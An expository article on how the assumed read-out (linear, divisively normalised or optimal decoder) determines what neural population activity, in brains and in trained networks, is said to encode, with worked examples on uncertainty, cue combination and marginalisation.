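# How the assumed read-out determines what neural activity is said to encode

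## Population activity, decoders and the word "encode"

Neuroscientists and researchers who study artificial neural networks often say that the joint activity of many units encodes a variable, such as the position of an object or the meaning of a word. The activity is a list of numbers, and a variable can be reflected in which units respond most, how strongly they all respond, or how unevenly the activity is spread across them. A later stage can use only some of these, depending on its read-out, the operation that turns the list into an estimate, a choice or the input of a further stage. A claim that activity encodes something therefore rests on an assumption about the read-out, which researchers often leave unstated.

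The form of a network's read-out can change how its activity reflects uncertainty. Orhan and Ma (2017), in *Efficient probabilistic inference in generic neural networks trained with non-probabilistic feedback*, trained small artificial networks to estimate quantities such as an object's location from noisy signals. They then examined how the hidden layer, the units between input and output, reflected the uncertainty of each estimate. In networks whose output was a weighted sum of the hidden activities, uncertainty was reflected in how sparse the activity was, meaning how few units carried most of it. In networks that divided this sum by the total activity, uncertainty was reflected in the average strength of the activity.

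### A small population tuned to position

Take seven neurons that respond to a spot of light somewhere along a line. Each neuron fires most when the spot is at the neuron's preferred position and less as the spot moves away. A plot of its average response against the position of the spot is its tuning curve. Let the preferred positions φᵢ be −3, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3, and let all the tuning curves be bell-shaped (Gaussian) with the same width σ = 1:

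fᵢ(s) = g · exp(−(s − φᵢ)² / 2σ²)

Here s is the position of the spot and g is the gain, a factor that multiplies every neuron's response. Raising image contrast scales the responses of orientation-selective neurons in visual cortex in roughly this way. Spike counts also vary between presentations of the same stimulus. A common model, which Orhan and Ma used for the inputs to their networks, draws each neuron's count independently from a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean.

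With the gain at 10 and the spot at position 1, a typical trial might give the population response vector r = (0, 0, 1, 6, 10, 6, 1), where each entry is one neuron's spike count. The mean activity is 24/7, or about 3.4 spikes per neuron. If the gain doubles, a typical trial looks like (0, 0, 2, 12, 20, 12, 2), and the mean activity doubles too.

A common measure of sparsity is kurtosis, which is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. Unlike mean activity, kurtosis is the same for both vectors, about 1.9, because a common factor cancels out of the ratio. If one neuron instead fires all 24 spikes and the other six stay silent, the mean activity is the same as in the first vector, but the kurtosis is 5.2. Mean activity and sparsity can therefore change independently, so one can carry information about a variable when the other does not.

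Unlike position, posterior uncertainty is a property of an observer's belief about the world rather than of the world itself, as Walker, Pohl and colleagues (2022) stress in *Studying the neural representations of uncertainty*. For an observer who has only the neural response, that belief is the posterior distribution p(s|r), the probability of each position given the observed counts. The uncertainty is the width of this distribution, often measured by its standard deviation, and the precision is the inverse of its variance. Bayes' rule gives the posterior from p(r|s), the probability of the counts given a position, and p(s), the probability of each position before the counts are observed.

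For the seven neurons this takes only a few lines. The logarithm of the Poisson probability of the counts is Σ rᵢ log fᵢ(s) − Σ fᵢ(s), plus terms that do not involve s. Away from the ends of the line, the tuning curves add up to nearly the same value wherever the spot is, so the second sum makes no difference to the comparison between positions. The gain enters the first sum only as a constant, and it drops out as well. What remains is −Σ rᵢ(s − φᵢ)² / 2σ², a parabola in s, which is the logarithm of a Gaussian. If all positions were equally likely beforehand, the posterior has

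mean = Σ φᵢrᵢ / Σ rᵢ  and  variance = σ² / Σ rᵢ.

The first response vector gives a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of about 0.20. Doubling the gain leaves the mean unchanged and reduces the standard deviation to about 0.14. In this population, precision is proportional to total activity, so uncertainty falls as activity rises.

That relation holds because the gain only multiplies the responses. Orhan and Ma point out that it fails for motion-selective neurons when the experimenter varies motion coherence, the degree to which the elements of a moving pattern travel together. They simulated a population in which lower coherence flattens the tuning curves and raises the baseline by just enough to keep the average response constant. The information about reliability in that population is in the shape of the activity pattern, so a read-out that uses only total activity cannot recover it.

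### Three read-outs

A linear read-out adds up the activities with fixed weights wᵢ and a constant b:

y = Σ wᵢrᵢ + b

A divisively normalised read-out divides a weighted sum by a measure of the overall size of the activity, here the total:

ŝ = Σ wᵢrᵢ / Σ rᵢ

In the preprint of the same paper, Orhan and Ma (2016) call this version a generalised centre-of-mass decoder. The name fits when each weight is the neuron's preferred position, because ŝ is then the point where the line would balance if each neuron's activity were a mass at φᵢ. Other measures of size, such as the standard deviation of the activities, can replace the total.

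The two formulas give different results when the gain changes. A linear read-out with weights φᵢ/24 and b = 0 correctly returns 1 for the first response vector, but returns 2 for the vector with doubled gain, although the spot has not moved. The normalised read-out with weights φᵢ returns 1 for both vectors.

An optimal decoder uses all the information in the activity, whatever computation this takes. It has no single formula in terms of weights, only a recipe:

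p(s|r) = p(r|s) p(s) / p(r)

followed by whatever summary the task calls for, such as the posterior mean if the aim is to keep squared errors small. The computation depends on how the responses arise. For the seven neurons the posterior mean happens to be exactly the normalised read-out with weights φᵢ, but the optimal decoder also supplies the variance, which the normalised estimate discards along with the total. With other tuning curves or other noise, the optimal decoder may look nothing like a weighted sum, divided or not.

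How far a linear read-out falls short of the optimum must be determined case by case. Linear decoders recover the path of a moving bar from retinal activity well enough that several groups have struggled to beat them. However, *Closed-Loop Estimation of Retinal Network Sensitivity by Local Empirical Linearization* used a model of the retina's responses to derive an upper bound on the performance of any decoder, and concluded that linear decoding is not optimal.

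### The system's own read-out and the analyst's decoder

Each of the three formulas can describe either a computation that a brain or network performs or one that a researcher performs on a recording. The literature often conflates the two.

In a trained network, the output weights turn hidden activity into an answer. During training, the error in that answer passes back through these weights and adjusts the earlier ones, so the network's own read-out helps determine which patterns of hidden activity develop. Retraining the network with a different read-out may produce a different hidden layer, as Orhan and Ma found. In a brain, the corresponding read-out is whatever the neurons of the next area do with the spikes they receive.

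The researcher records r on many trials for which s is known, then fits an analyst's decoder to some of the trials and scores it on the rest. A different decoder may score better or worse on the same recorded activity.

de-Wit, Alexander and colleagues (2016), in *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?*, call the two standpoints "cortex-as-receiver" and "experimenter-as-receiver", and argue that much of cognitive neuroscience adopts the second while drawing conclusions about the first. Their illustration is a thermostat whose temperature gauge sends current down a wire to a heater. One heater might run for as long as current flows, another might switch between on and off at every pulse, and yet another might respond only to the timing of the pulses. A meter on the wire cannot tell an engineer which feature of the current matters, since that depends on the heater. The same goes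 for V1, the primary visual cortex. The plausible receivers of its output are neighbouring visual areas such as V2 and MT, and hardly the motor cortex that presses the button in an experiment. A correlation between V1 activity and button presses thus leaves open which feature of that activity V2 responds to, if any.

Whether a decoder is good also depends on its purpose. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, distinguish decoders that measure a statistical relation from decoders that model how the brain reads the activity. A decoder that measures a statistical relation should be as flexible as the data allow, because one that is too simple will miss information. To model the brain's read-out, researchers often restrict themselves to linear decoders, on the assumption that a single downstream neuron or layer can compute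 a weighted sum. Information that a linear decoder can recover is called "explicit" information.

The restriction makes a decoder more plausible but does not make it a model of the mechanism. In *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2019) observe that a decoder of sensory activity usually maps responses back to the stimulus, whereas the brain has to turn the signal into an action. They make an exception for decoders that predict behaviour, including its errors. They also note that the same processing between area X and area Y counts as decoding for a researcher who studies X and as encoding for one who studies Y.

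"Encode" has a narrow sense in theoretical neuroscience, where an encoding model is p(r|s), a description of how stimuli give rise to responses. This definition doesn't assume a reader. Researchers assume one when they make the stronger claim that the activity carries a variable in a particular feature, such as its mean or its sparsity, for something else to use.

### Why it is too little that some decoder succeeds

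One might hope to avoid the choice of a read-out altogether by saying that activity encodes whatever some decoder, however elaborate, can recover from it. The trouble with this standard comes from a theorem of information theory. The mutual information between s and r is

I(s; r) = H(s) − H(s|r)

where the entropy H(s) measures the uncertainty about s before anyone sees the response and H(s|r) the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. If a stage r₂ receives everything it has about s from an earlier stage r₁, then

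I(s; r₂) ≤ I(s; r₁).

This is the data processing inequality, which means that processing can preserve or lose information about s but never add any. Similarly, the optimal decoder of r₂ cannot be more accurate than the optimal decoder of r₁ (*Assessing the Relevance of Specific Response Features in the Neural Code*), because anyone who has r₁ can carry out the processing that produces r₂, including any random noise, and then apply any decoder of r₂.

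The standard example comes from vision. The light-sensitive cells of the eye turn a scene into something like an array of pixels. Rust (2017) explains in *Do rats see like we see?* that the same object can produce very different pixel patterns depending on its distance, the viewing angle and the lighting, and that different objects can produce similar ones. The brain has to reorganise these patterns before it can identify anything. But all the visual information the brain receives about an object comes through the eye, so if any decoder can distinguish cats from dogs in inferior temporal cortex, an area late in the visual pathway, some decoder can also distinguish them in the retina. By the proposed standard, the retina then encodes cats too, so the standard doesn't distinguish the eye from the brain areas that recognise objects.

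The later stages of the visual system change the format of the information. Kriegeskorte and Douglas point out that a linear decoder can separate one photograph of a cat from one photograph of a dog almost anywhere in the visual system, including the retina, because any two different images produce different responses. The important test is whether a decoder trained on some cats and dogs can classify others. In the retina, the responses to the two categories are so entangled that no linear decoder should be able to do this. *Representational untangling by the firing rate nonlinearity in V1 simple cells* describes the boundaries between objects as untangled in inferior temporal cortex, where a linear decoder can recover the object's identity.

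Pohl and colleagues note that sophisticated models can already recover object category from early visual areas. *Object recognition in primates* reports that signals in these areas are enough for reasonable accuracy when the discrimination is simple.

The inequality applies to a whole stage of processing, not to single neurons. It is therefore consistent with the results of Tafazoli, Safaai and colleagues (2017) in *Emergence of transformation-tolerant representations of visual objects in rat lateral extrastriate cortex*. They found that in rats, the information about object identity that survives changes in an object's appearance increases from V1 to LL, a later visual area. They measured that information in individual neurons, and a single late neuron can pool the signals of many early ones. The inequality also requires that each stage receive information about the stimulus only through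 the stage before it. Kriegeskorte and Douglas note that about a third of all possible connections between pairs of visual cortical areas exist, so this information may reach one cortical area by a route that bypasses another, although it cannot reach the brain without passing through the eye.

Language models raise the same problem. BERT converts a sentence into a set of vectors. According to *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021), these vectors provably keep the same information about any task as the original sentence, yet they are much more useful to the models that take them as input. Allowing any function as a decoder hides this difference because, as *Conditional probing* (2021) notes, two representations are then equally useful whenever each can be converted into the other without loss.

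Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, build the limit into the measure. They fix a family V of permitted predictors, for instance all linear ones, and replace each entropy with the uncertainty that remains for the best predictor in the family:

I_V(r → s) = H_V(s) − H_V(s|r)

Usable information in this sense can increase with processing, which violates the data processing inequality. If V, the family of allowed read-outs, includes only linear ones, inferior temporal cortex can hold more usable information about cats than the retina does, as vision scientists had wanted to say. The amount depends on V, so anyone who reports it has to specify V.

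A decoder's failure also proves little. Pohl and colleagues show that a decoder's score sets only a lower bound on the information present, and that it may be low because the decoder is too simple or the recording too short. If a decoder scores higher on area A than on area B, the reason may be that its form suits A's format better. Even a high score from a suitably restricted decoder shows what a receiver of that kind could extract. Researchers dispute whether such a score is good evidence of what the activity represents, and Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) argue in *Decoding the Brain* that it is not.

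## What each read-out can and cannot detect, in theory

Any limit on which read-outs are permitted makes some differences between activity patterns irrelevant, because no permitted read-out responds to them. For linear and divisively normalised read-outs, simple algebra is enough to identify these differences.

A feature of the activity is invisible to a read-out if changing the feature leaves the output unchanged. In symbols, if D is the read-out and T is a change such as doubling every response, T is invisible to D when

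D(T(r)) = D(r)

for every response r that the population produces. A feature may track a variable perfectly in a recording and still be useless to a later stage, if it is invisible to every read-out that the stage could apply. Whoever fixes the class of allowed read-outs therefore also fixes which features can count as encoding the variable.

A single linear read-out misses much more than the whole class of linear read-outs does. A weighted sum of 100 activities stays the same under any change Δ for which Σ wᵢΔᵢ = 0, and such changes form a 99-dimensional space. But a sum with different weights can detect any given nonzero change in that space. The class as a whole still cannot make certain distinctions between sets of patterns, such as between dense and sparse activity.

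### Doubling every response

Five neurons with preferred positions (−2, −1, 0, 1, 2) respond to a spot of light with (0, 1, 3, 4, 2) spikes. Multiplying each response by the neuron's preferred position and summing gives −1 + 4 + 4 = 7. The neurons fire 10 spikes in total, so the normalised estimate is 7/10 = 0.7. As with the seven neurons earlier, doubling every response doubles the weighted sum, to 14, but leaves the normalised estimate at 0.7.

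No choice of weights makes a linear read-out of these neurons depend on the spot's position but not on the gain. If Σ wᵢrᵢ + b is the same for r and 2r, then Σ wᵢrᵢ must be zero and the output is the constant b. If this holds for the responses to every position, the output is b wherever the spot is. The normalised read-out gives the same result for r and 2r whatever its weights, so it cannot detect contrast or anything else that only scales the responses.

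The normalised read-out is, however, less tolerant of a uniform rise in baseline firing than this particular linear read-out. If every neuron fires one extra spike, the pattern becomes (1, 2, 4, 5, 3). The weighted sum is still 7, because the preferred positions add up to zero, but the total rises from 10 to 15. The normalised estimate therefore drops from 0.7 to 0.47, a shift of about a quarter of the distance between neighbouring neurons.

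### Dense and sparse patterns

Suppose four neurons respond with a dense pattern, (2, 2, 2, 2), on some trials and with one of two sparse patterns, (4, 0, 4, 0) or (0, 4, 0, 4), on others. The dense pattern is the midpoint of the two sparse ones, so if a linear read-out gives *a* for one sparse pattern and *b* for the other, it gives (*a* + *b*)/2 for the dense pattern. No threshold on the output can therefore put both sparse patterns on one side and the dense pattern on the other. Dividing the responses by their total doesn't help, because the total is 8 for all three patterns.

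Summing the squares of the responses does separate them, giving 16 for the dense pattern and 32 for either sparse one. This sum also rises with the gain, so a dense pattern at double gain, (4, 4, 4, 4), scores 64. Dividing by the square of the total response removes this effect and gives 0.25 for the dense pattern and 0.5 for the sparse ones at any gain. Kurtosis cannot be used here because the dense pattern has zero variance.

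Decoders of noisy activity can also need squares. In *Unraveling Functional Diversity of Cortical Synaptic Architecture*, Yates and Scholl (2022) derived the optimal decoder for the orientation of a grating, given a population whose responses are tuning curves plus Gaussian noise. The covariance of the noise describes how the responses vary, individually and together, from trial to trial. If it is the same for every orientation, the decoder needs only one weighted sum and one constant per orientation, then an exponential and a division to turn these numbers into probabilities. If the covariance depends on the orientation, the optimal read-out is quadratic. The four neurons show why, since a stimulus that always evokes the dense pattern has the same average response as one that evokes the two sparse patterns equally often, and the two stimuli differ only in how the responses vary.

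How far theorists should restrict the brain to linear read-outs is partly an empirical question. Yates and Scholl compared their optimal weights with the tuning of dendritic spines, the sites of excitatory synapses, on individual neurons in ferret V1. When the simulated inputs were as varied as real V1 neurons, the optimal weights onto one neuron were also diverse, much like the tuning of the spines. This match makes it plausible that a cortical neuron computes the kind of weighted sum a good decoder needs, although the input population was hypothetical. However, Haefner, Savin and colleagues (2024) note in *How does the brain compute with probabilities?* that theorists typically assume linear operations are easy for neural circuits, even though single neurons can perform more complex ones.

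In Orhan and Ma's networks, uncertainty appeared in sparsity when the output was linear and in mean activity when it was normalised. In each case, this is the feature that the network's own read-out cannot detect. The result makes sense because the networks were estimating something like position, and a good estimate of position should not move merely because the signal has become more reliable. Reliability can vary in the hidden layer without disturbing the estimate only if it affects features that the output does not depend on. Orhan and Ma use an approximate calculation to show how a hidden layer can become sparser as the input gain rises while its mean activity hardly changes.

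A later stage that needs the uncertainty must then apply a different read-out, and Orhan and Ma expect non-linear functions of the hidden activity to recover it. The claim that a network encodes uncertainty in sparsity therefore involves two read-outs, because the analyst computes the kurtosis to detect sparsity that must not affect the network's own read-out.

### Total activity as precision, or as something else

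For a Poisson population like the seven neurons, the posterior is a Gaussian whose mean is the normalised sum, ŝ = Σ φᵢrᵢ / R, and whose variance is σ²/R, where R is the total activity. Completing the square in its logarithm, −Σ rᵢ(s − φᵢ)² / 2σ², shows where the two come from:

Σ rᵢ(s − φᵢ)² = R(s − ŝ)² + Σ rᵢ(φᵢ − ŝ)².

The last term drops out because it does not contain s. The ratio gives the position, and the total gives the precision. For the five neurons, with σ = 1, the variance falls from 0.1 to 0.05 when every response doubles.

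Zemel, Dayan and Pouget (1998), in *Probabilistic Interpretation of Population Codes*, gave this derivation to show how little such a posterior can express. It has a single peak, so it could not represent a rat's uncertainty about which of two places it is in. And because spike counts are whole numbers, a single spike makes the posterior no wider than a tuning curve, so it cannot represent broader uncertainty. They add that these limits are not strict if the neurons have some baseline activity or tuning curves of another shape.

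They compared it with a decoder that Anderson and Van Essen had proposed in 1994. It assigns each neuron a fixed bump-shaped distribution ψᵢ(s) and mixes the bumps in proportion to each neuron's share of the activity:

p(s) = Σ (rᵢ / R) ψᵢ(s)

If each bump is centred on its neuron's preferred position, the mixture's mean is again ŝ, but its variance is the variance of a single bump plus Σ rᵢ(φᵢ − ŝ)² / R. This added term measures how widely the activity is spread around ŝ. Apart from the division by R, it is the same term that dropped out of the Poisson posterior.

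| Responses | Weighted sum | Total | Normalised estimate | Variance under the Poisson decoder | Variance under the mixture decoder, beyond that of one bump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 3, 4, 2) | 7 | 10 | 0.7 | 0.10 | 0.81 |
| (0, 2, 6, 8, 4) | 14 | 20 | 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.81 |
| (0, 0, 3, 7, 0) | 7 | 10 | 0.7 | 0.10 | 0.21 |

The two decoders give the same position in every row but differ in what changes the uncertainty. Doubling the responses changes it only under the Poisson decoder, while concentrating the same ten spikes in two neurons changes it only under the mixture decoder. A researcher will therefore conclude that the population encodes uncertainty in its mean activity if they assume the Poisson decoder, or in the shape of the pattern if they assume the mixture decoder.

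Total activity might instead indicate whether a stimulus is present, rather than precision. Zemel and colleagues consider a display of moving dots so faint that an animal can hardly tell whether it is there. Low activity in MT, an area with many motion-selective neurons, might then reflect doubt about whether the dots are there rather than about their direction. The mixture decoder loses this information when it divides by the total activity, but Zemel and colleagues show how to restore it with an extra rule that treats the total divided by its largest possible value as the probability that a stimulus is present.

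They also discuss a proposal that total activity indicates how many items are present, so that double the activity might mean two stimuli instead of one. That reading requires an independent standard for how much activity one item should produce. It is also hard to reconcile with the finding that adding motion in an orthogonal direction can suppress an MT neuron's response to its preferred direction. Spike counts alone cannot determine which reading is right. *A Biologically Realistic Model of Saccadic Eye Control with Probabilistic Population Codes* (2012) therefore treats deciding what the gain encodes as a critical step for the modeller, one that depends on the system being modelled.

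### Combining cues by addition

In a probabilistic population code, the activity on a single trial represents a probability distribution over a variable rather than one value. The Poisson population is the simplest case. Much of the idea's appeal comes from a 2006 result by Ma and others showing how easily such populations can combine evidence.

Suppose that an observer both sees and hears an object and wants to know where it is. If the noise in the two senses is independent, Bayes' rule multiplies the two likelihoods, so their logarithms add. For two Poisson populations with the same tuning curves, the part of the sum that depends on the position is

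Σ r₁ᵢ log fᵢ(s) + Σ r₂ᵢ log fᵢ(s) = Σ (r₁ᵢ + r₂ᵢ) log fᵢ(s).

A third population whose responses are r₁ + r₂ therefore has the correct combined posterior. For example, if the visual population responds with (0, 1, 3, 4, 2), its estimate is 0.7 with variance 0.1, and if the auditory population responds with (0, 2, 2, 1, 0), its estimate is −0.2 with variance 0.2. The sum is (0, 3, 5, 5, 2), which gives an estimate of 6/15 = 0.4 with variance 1/15. Bayes' rule gives the same result. It weights each estimate by its precision, so the combined estimate is (10 × 0.7 − 5 × 0.2)/15 = 0.4. No neuron has to compute the weights, because the more reliable cue contributes more spikes to the sum.

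Populations with different tuning curves need fixed weights in the sum, but still no multiplication, as long as the variability of the responses has a suitable form. This is a requirement on the probability of the responses given the stimulus and the gain g:

p(r|s, g) = φ(r, g) exp(Σ hᵢ(s)rᵢ)

Here φ is any function of the responses and the gain, and the hᵢ are functions of the stimulus alone. The responses carry information about the stimulus only through sums of the spike counts weighted by hᵢ(s). Independent Poisson neurons meet the condition with hᵢ(s) = log fᵢ(s). Neurons with correlated noise can also meet it, but their variances and covariances must grow in proportion to the gain, as their average responses do. The Fano factor, which is the variance of a neuron's spike count divided by its mean, then stays constant as the gain changes. Theorists call variability of this form Poisson-like.

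A plain sum of two populations' responses is not optimal when the noise has a fixed size. If every neuron's response has Gaussian noise with the same variance at all gains, doubling the gain doubles the signal but leaves the noise unchanged, so the precision quadruples. The responses only double, so a plain sum gives the higher-gain population too little influence. The optimal combination is g₁r₁ + g₂r₂, where g is each population's gain and r its response, and the network would have to estimate both gains on every trial to compute it.

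Reliability must also affect the neurons' responses only by multiplying them. Orhan and Ma point out that contrast violates this condition in speed-selective neurons, where it changes the preferred speed as well as the size of the response. Adding the responses is then no longer optimal, but Orhan and Ma found that trained networks could still combine such cues almost optimally.

The addition yields a population with the right posterior, but a single best estimate still requires a division. Orhan and Ma write it as

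ŝ = Σ φᵢ(r₁ᵢ + r₂ᵢ) / Σ (r₁ᵢ + r₂ᵢ),

which is the normalised read-out of the summed activity. The formula is exact only if all positions on an unlimited line are equally likely beforehand. At the high noise levels of their simulations the approximation can be poor, so Orhan and Ma computed the optimal estimates numerically.

### Why marginalisation needs products and division

Many tasks require an observer to infer one variable from evidence that also depends on others. Marginalisation means summing the joint probability over all values of the unwanted variables. A standard example is the location of an object relative to the head, s, which is the sum of its location relative to the eye, s₁, and the position of the eye, s₂. One population responds to s₁ and another to s₂, and the posterior for s adds up every combination of the two that gives the same sum:

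p(s|r₁, r₂) = ∫ p(s₁|r₁) p(s₂ = s − s₁|r₂) ds₁

When both posteriors are Gaussian, their means add and so do their variances. If the responses from the cue combination example instead represent two different variables, the estimate of s is 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5 and its variance is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. This variance is larger than that of either input, whereas in cue combination it was smaller than both.

Suppose that the output is again to be a Poisson-like population with tuning width σ, so that other areas can use it in the same way. Its total activity R₃ must satisfy σ²/R₃ = σ²/R₁ + σ²/R₂, or

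R₃ = R₁R₂ / (R₁ + R₂).

This is a product of the input activities divided by their sum. For totals of 10 and 5 spikes, it gives 3.3 spikes, whereas cue combination gave 15. No weighted sum aR₁ + bR₂ can replace it. If the second population is almost silent, the eye's position is nearly unknown, so R₃ must be close to zero however active the first population is. Therefore a must be zero, and by the same argument so must b.

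Estimating s is less demanding than computing its uncertainty. Orhan and Ma express the estimate as a ratio of two sums of products r₁ᵢr₂ⱼ, and in this task the optimal rule for it does not depend on the reliability of either input, although the uncertainty does. A circuit that passes on only the estimate could therefore get the total activity of its output wrong without losing accuracy, but the same error would distort the posterior in a circuit that passes on the whole distribution. For this reason, *A Biologically Realistic Model of Saccadic Eye Control with Probabilistic Population Codes* describes maintaining the appropriate gain in the output as a key part of marginalisation.

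*Marginalization in neural circuits with divisive normalization* (Beck, Latham and Pouget, 2011) showed that networks with a quadratic non-linearity and divisive normalisation can perform several common marginalisations near-optimally. The result requires constant Fano factors and tuning curves whose shape does not change with the gain, both of which experimenters often report. The paper argued that the same two operations could serve visual search, odour recognition and causal reasoning as well as coordinate transformations. The theory gave a second function to divisive normalisation, which physiologists had already found throughout the visual system and explained as contrast gain control.

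However, although the population as a whole must multiply and divide, individual neurons need not. *Marginalization in Random Nonlinear Neural Networks* reports that a network with one hidden layer of sigmoidal units can perform essentially the same computation. The network's hidden weights are random, and only its output weights are trained. Orhan and Ma got much worse results from random networks than from fully trained ones of the same size, and the theory they cite suggests that random networks may need exponentially more neurons. But their fully trained networks did well, with hidden units that only add up their inputs and set negative sums to zero. The number of hidden units these networks needed grew more slowly than the number of inputs, whereas in the quadratic designs it grows at least as fast as the square of the number of inputs.

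*Source Invariance and Probabilistic Transfer* (2024) argues that the networks of Beck and colleagues can learn to approximate marginalisation for a given task, but that nothing constrains them to marginalise when the task changes. Population codes in their current form therefore do not explain how an animal could apply what it has learned about uncertainty in one task to another.

The difficulty of marginalising is specific to this format. Haefner and colleagues stress that the product and sum rules of probability are harder to implement under some theories of how neurons represent probabilities than under others. In a probabilistic population code, activity is related to the logarithm of a probability, so multiplying distributions is easy and summing them is hard. If activity is proportional to the probabilities themselves, as in the mixture decoder, summing over an unwanted variable takes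 only addition, while combining independent cues takes multiplication. A theorist who restricts the brain to linear operations therefore has to specify which quantity those operations are meant to compute.

### Where the division takes place

Some process has to divide by 10 to get the estimate 0.7 from the responses (0, 1, 3, 4, 2). If the division happens inside the population, the neurons' firing rates are already (0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.2), in arbitrary units. A linear read-out then gives 0.7 at any gain, and the total is always 1, so mean activity carries no information about precision. If the division is part of the read-out, the recorded rates are the original ones, and their total still carries information about precision. The division can also happen in the next layer, whose neurons receive weighted sums of the original rates and then inhibit one another. In that case, the synapses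 between the layers form a linear read-out of the recorded population, while the synapses and the inhibition together form a normalised one. All these arrangements produce the same estimate from the same stimulus. What a researcher says the population encodes, and in which feature of its activity, depends on where the researcher places the boundary between the population and its read-out.

Real normalisation rarely removes the gain completely. *Relating sparse and predictive coding to divisive normalization* gives a common formula for it, in which each neuron's linear response Lᵢ turns into

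γLᵢⁿ / (ρⁿ + Σ Lₖⁿ).

The parameters γ, ρ and n set the shape of the response curve. With γ = 1, n = 1 and ρ = 10, the five neurons' total after normalisation is 10/20 = 0.5 at the original gain and 20/30 = 0.67 after the gain doubles, so it rises by a third instead of doubling. A linear read-out with the preferred positions as weights gives 0.35 and 0.47, which is closer to gain invariance than before but still not gain-invariant. A later stage that divides by the remaining total recovers 0.7 in both cases. In such a circuit, the population does part of the division and its read-out does the rest. Normalisation strength can also vary within a population. *Neuronal heterogeneity of normalization strength in a circuit model* found that it differed between model neurons, and that the more strongly normalised ones encoded more information about the stimulus per spike.

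One long-standing proposal places divisive normalisation in the receiving layer. In *Divisive Normalization, Line Attractor Networks and Ideal Observers*, Denève, Pouget and Latham (1998) used simulations to show that normalisation in a noisy network comes close to maximum likelihood estimation, which picks the stimulus that makes the observed responses most probable. They suggested that every cortical layer may act as an ideal observer of the layer before it. Normalisation within V2 would then belong to the read-out of V1, and normalisation within V1 to the read-out of V1's inputs. Whether inhibition in V1 counts as part of the population or part of the decoder would therefore depend on whether a researcher is decoding V1 or its inputs.

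More generally, Haefner and colleagues note that a Bayesian model has to specify the observation on which the posterior depends, which requires deciding where the system begins. Vision scientists can treat the image as the observation and include the retina's processing in the inference, or treat the retina as a sensor and its output as the observation. Descriptions of the code also overlap. *A probabilistic population code based on neural samples* (2018) shows that activity generated as random samples from a posterior can also qualify as a probabilistic population code. In Orhan and Ma's networks for continuous variables, the hidden layers approximately preserve Poisson-like variability if the final decoder divides by the total hidden activity, but not if it is purely linear.

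Later computations limit the choice of boundary, though. Haefner and colleagues say that activity represents a probability distribution only if later computations are consistent with the proposed mapping from activity to probabilities. Cue combination shows how this requirement can rule out a description. Suppose that the visual and auditory populations each divided their activity by its total before a later area added the results. Their activities would be (0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.2) and (0, 0.4, 0.4, 0.2, 0), and the normalised estimate from the sum would be 0.25, the plain average of 0.7 and −0.2. This gives the unreliable cue as much weight as the reliable one. An animal that weights its cues by reliability, and whose later area only adds, therefore cannot have discarded both totals before the addition.

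## Networks trained with a linear or a normalised read-out

The read-out formula determines which changes in activity leave the output unchanged, but not which of these changes will occur in a network that learns a task. A network with a linear output can make its estimate independent of gain in several ways, such as keeping the mean activity of its hidden layer constant or letting the mean vary only through units whose output weights are zero. To find out what training produces in practice, Orhan and Ma trained small networks on tasks with a known optimal solution and measured how the hidden activity changed with the strength of the input. They then trained new networks with a different output formula.

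### Inputs, tasks and feedback

The inputs were populations of Poisson neurons like those in the earlier examples, usually with 50 neurons each. Orhan and Ma varied the gain of each population from trial to trial, so that some trials supplied stronger and therefore more reliable evidence than others. In cue combination, each of the two gains took one of five values from 0.25 to 1.25, which made 25 combinations. The hidden layer had 200 rectified linear units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant called its bias, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise.

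Three of the seven main tasks required a numerical output: cue combination, coordinate transformation and Kalman filtering. This output was a weighted sum of the hidden activities. In Kalman filtering, the network follows a drifting signal by combining each noisy observation with its previous estimate.

The other four tasks called for a judgement between categories. In causal inference, the network judged whether two measurements came from one source or two. In visual search, it judged whether a target was present among four items. In stimulus demixing, it judged which of four sources, such as odours, were present in a mixture. In binary categorisation, it assigned an orientation to one of two overlapping classes with the same average orientation but different spreads. For these four tasks, the network passed the weighted sum through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that turns any number into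 a probability between 0 and 1.

After each training trial, the networks received the true value or the correct category, and backpropagation adjusted their weights to reduce the error. They never received a posterior distribution or any information about how reliable the inputs were. The trained networks still came close to the optimal estimates, which in most tasks depend on giving more weight to more reliable evidence. Reference models that ignored differences in reliability did much worse, except in coordinate transformation, where the best estimate does not depend on reliability.

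The networks also generalised to combinations of gains that did not occur in training. Orhan and Ma trained one cue combination network on 50 examples in which the two gains were either both 5 or both 25, so the two cues were always about equally reliable. When tested with one gain up to five times the other, the network still gave the stronger cue about the right amount of extra weight, and its error was only 10.9% above the optimum.

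### Whether the hidden layer keeps the uncertainty

A network that only has to output an estimate could discard the uncertainty once it has weighted the cues, but in Kalman filtering it must keep the uncertainty because the correct weight for the next observation depends on how uncertain the current estimate is. To test whether the hidden layer encoded uncertainty in cue combination and coordinate transformation, Orhan and Ma froze its trained weights, placed it in a larger network with a third input population, and trained the rest of that network to combine all three inputs.

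The earlier cue combination example shows why this is a test for uncertainty. The visual and auditory populations together gave an estimate of 0.4 with a precision of 15. If a third cue indicates 1.0 with a precision of 5, the best combined estimate is (15 × 0.4 + 5 × 1.0)/20 = 0.55. If the first two inputs are three times weaker, they still give 0.4, but their precision falls to 5 and the best combined estimate is 0.7. The larger network can distinguish these cases only if the frozen layer passes on information about precision as well as the value 0.4.

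Orhan and Ma's larger networks combined the three inputs almost optimally, even when the frozen layer came from a network trained on coordinate transformation, a task that did not require the uncertainty. The result also held for networks trained to minimise absolute rather than squared error.

However, a hidden layer can pass this test without computing any uncertainty. Kalburge and Lengyel (2025), in *When sufficiency is insufficient*, point out that a layer that merely copies its inputs would pass, since the inputs contain everything a later stage needs to work out the posterior. They call it the "readout fallacy" to conclude that a population performs Bayesian computation because a decoder can recover the posterior from it.

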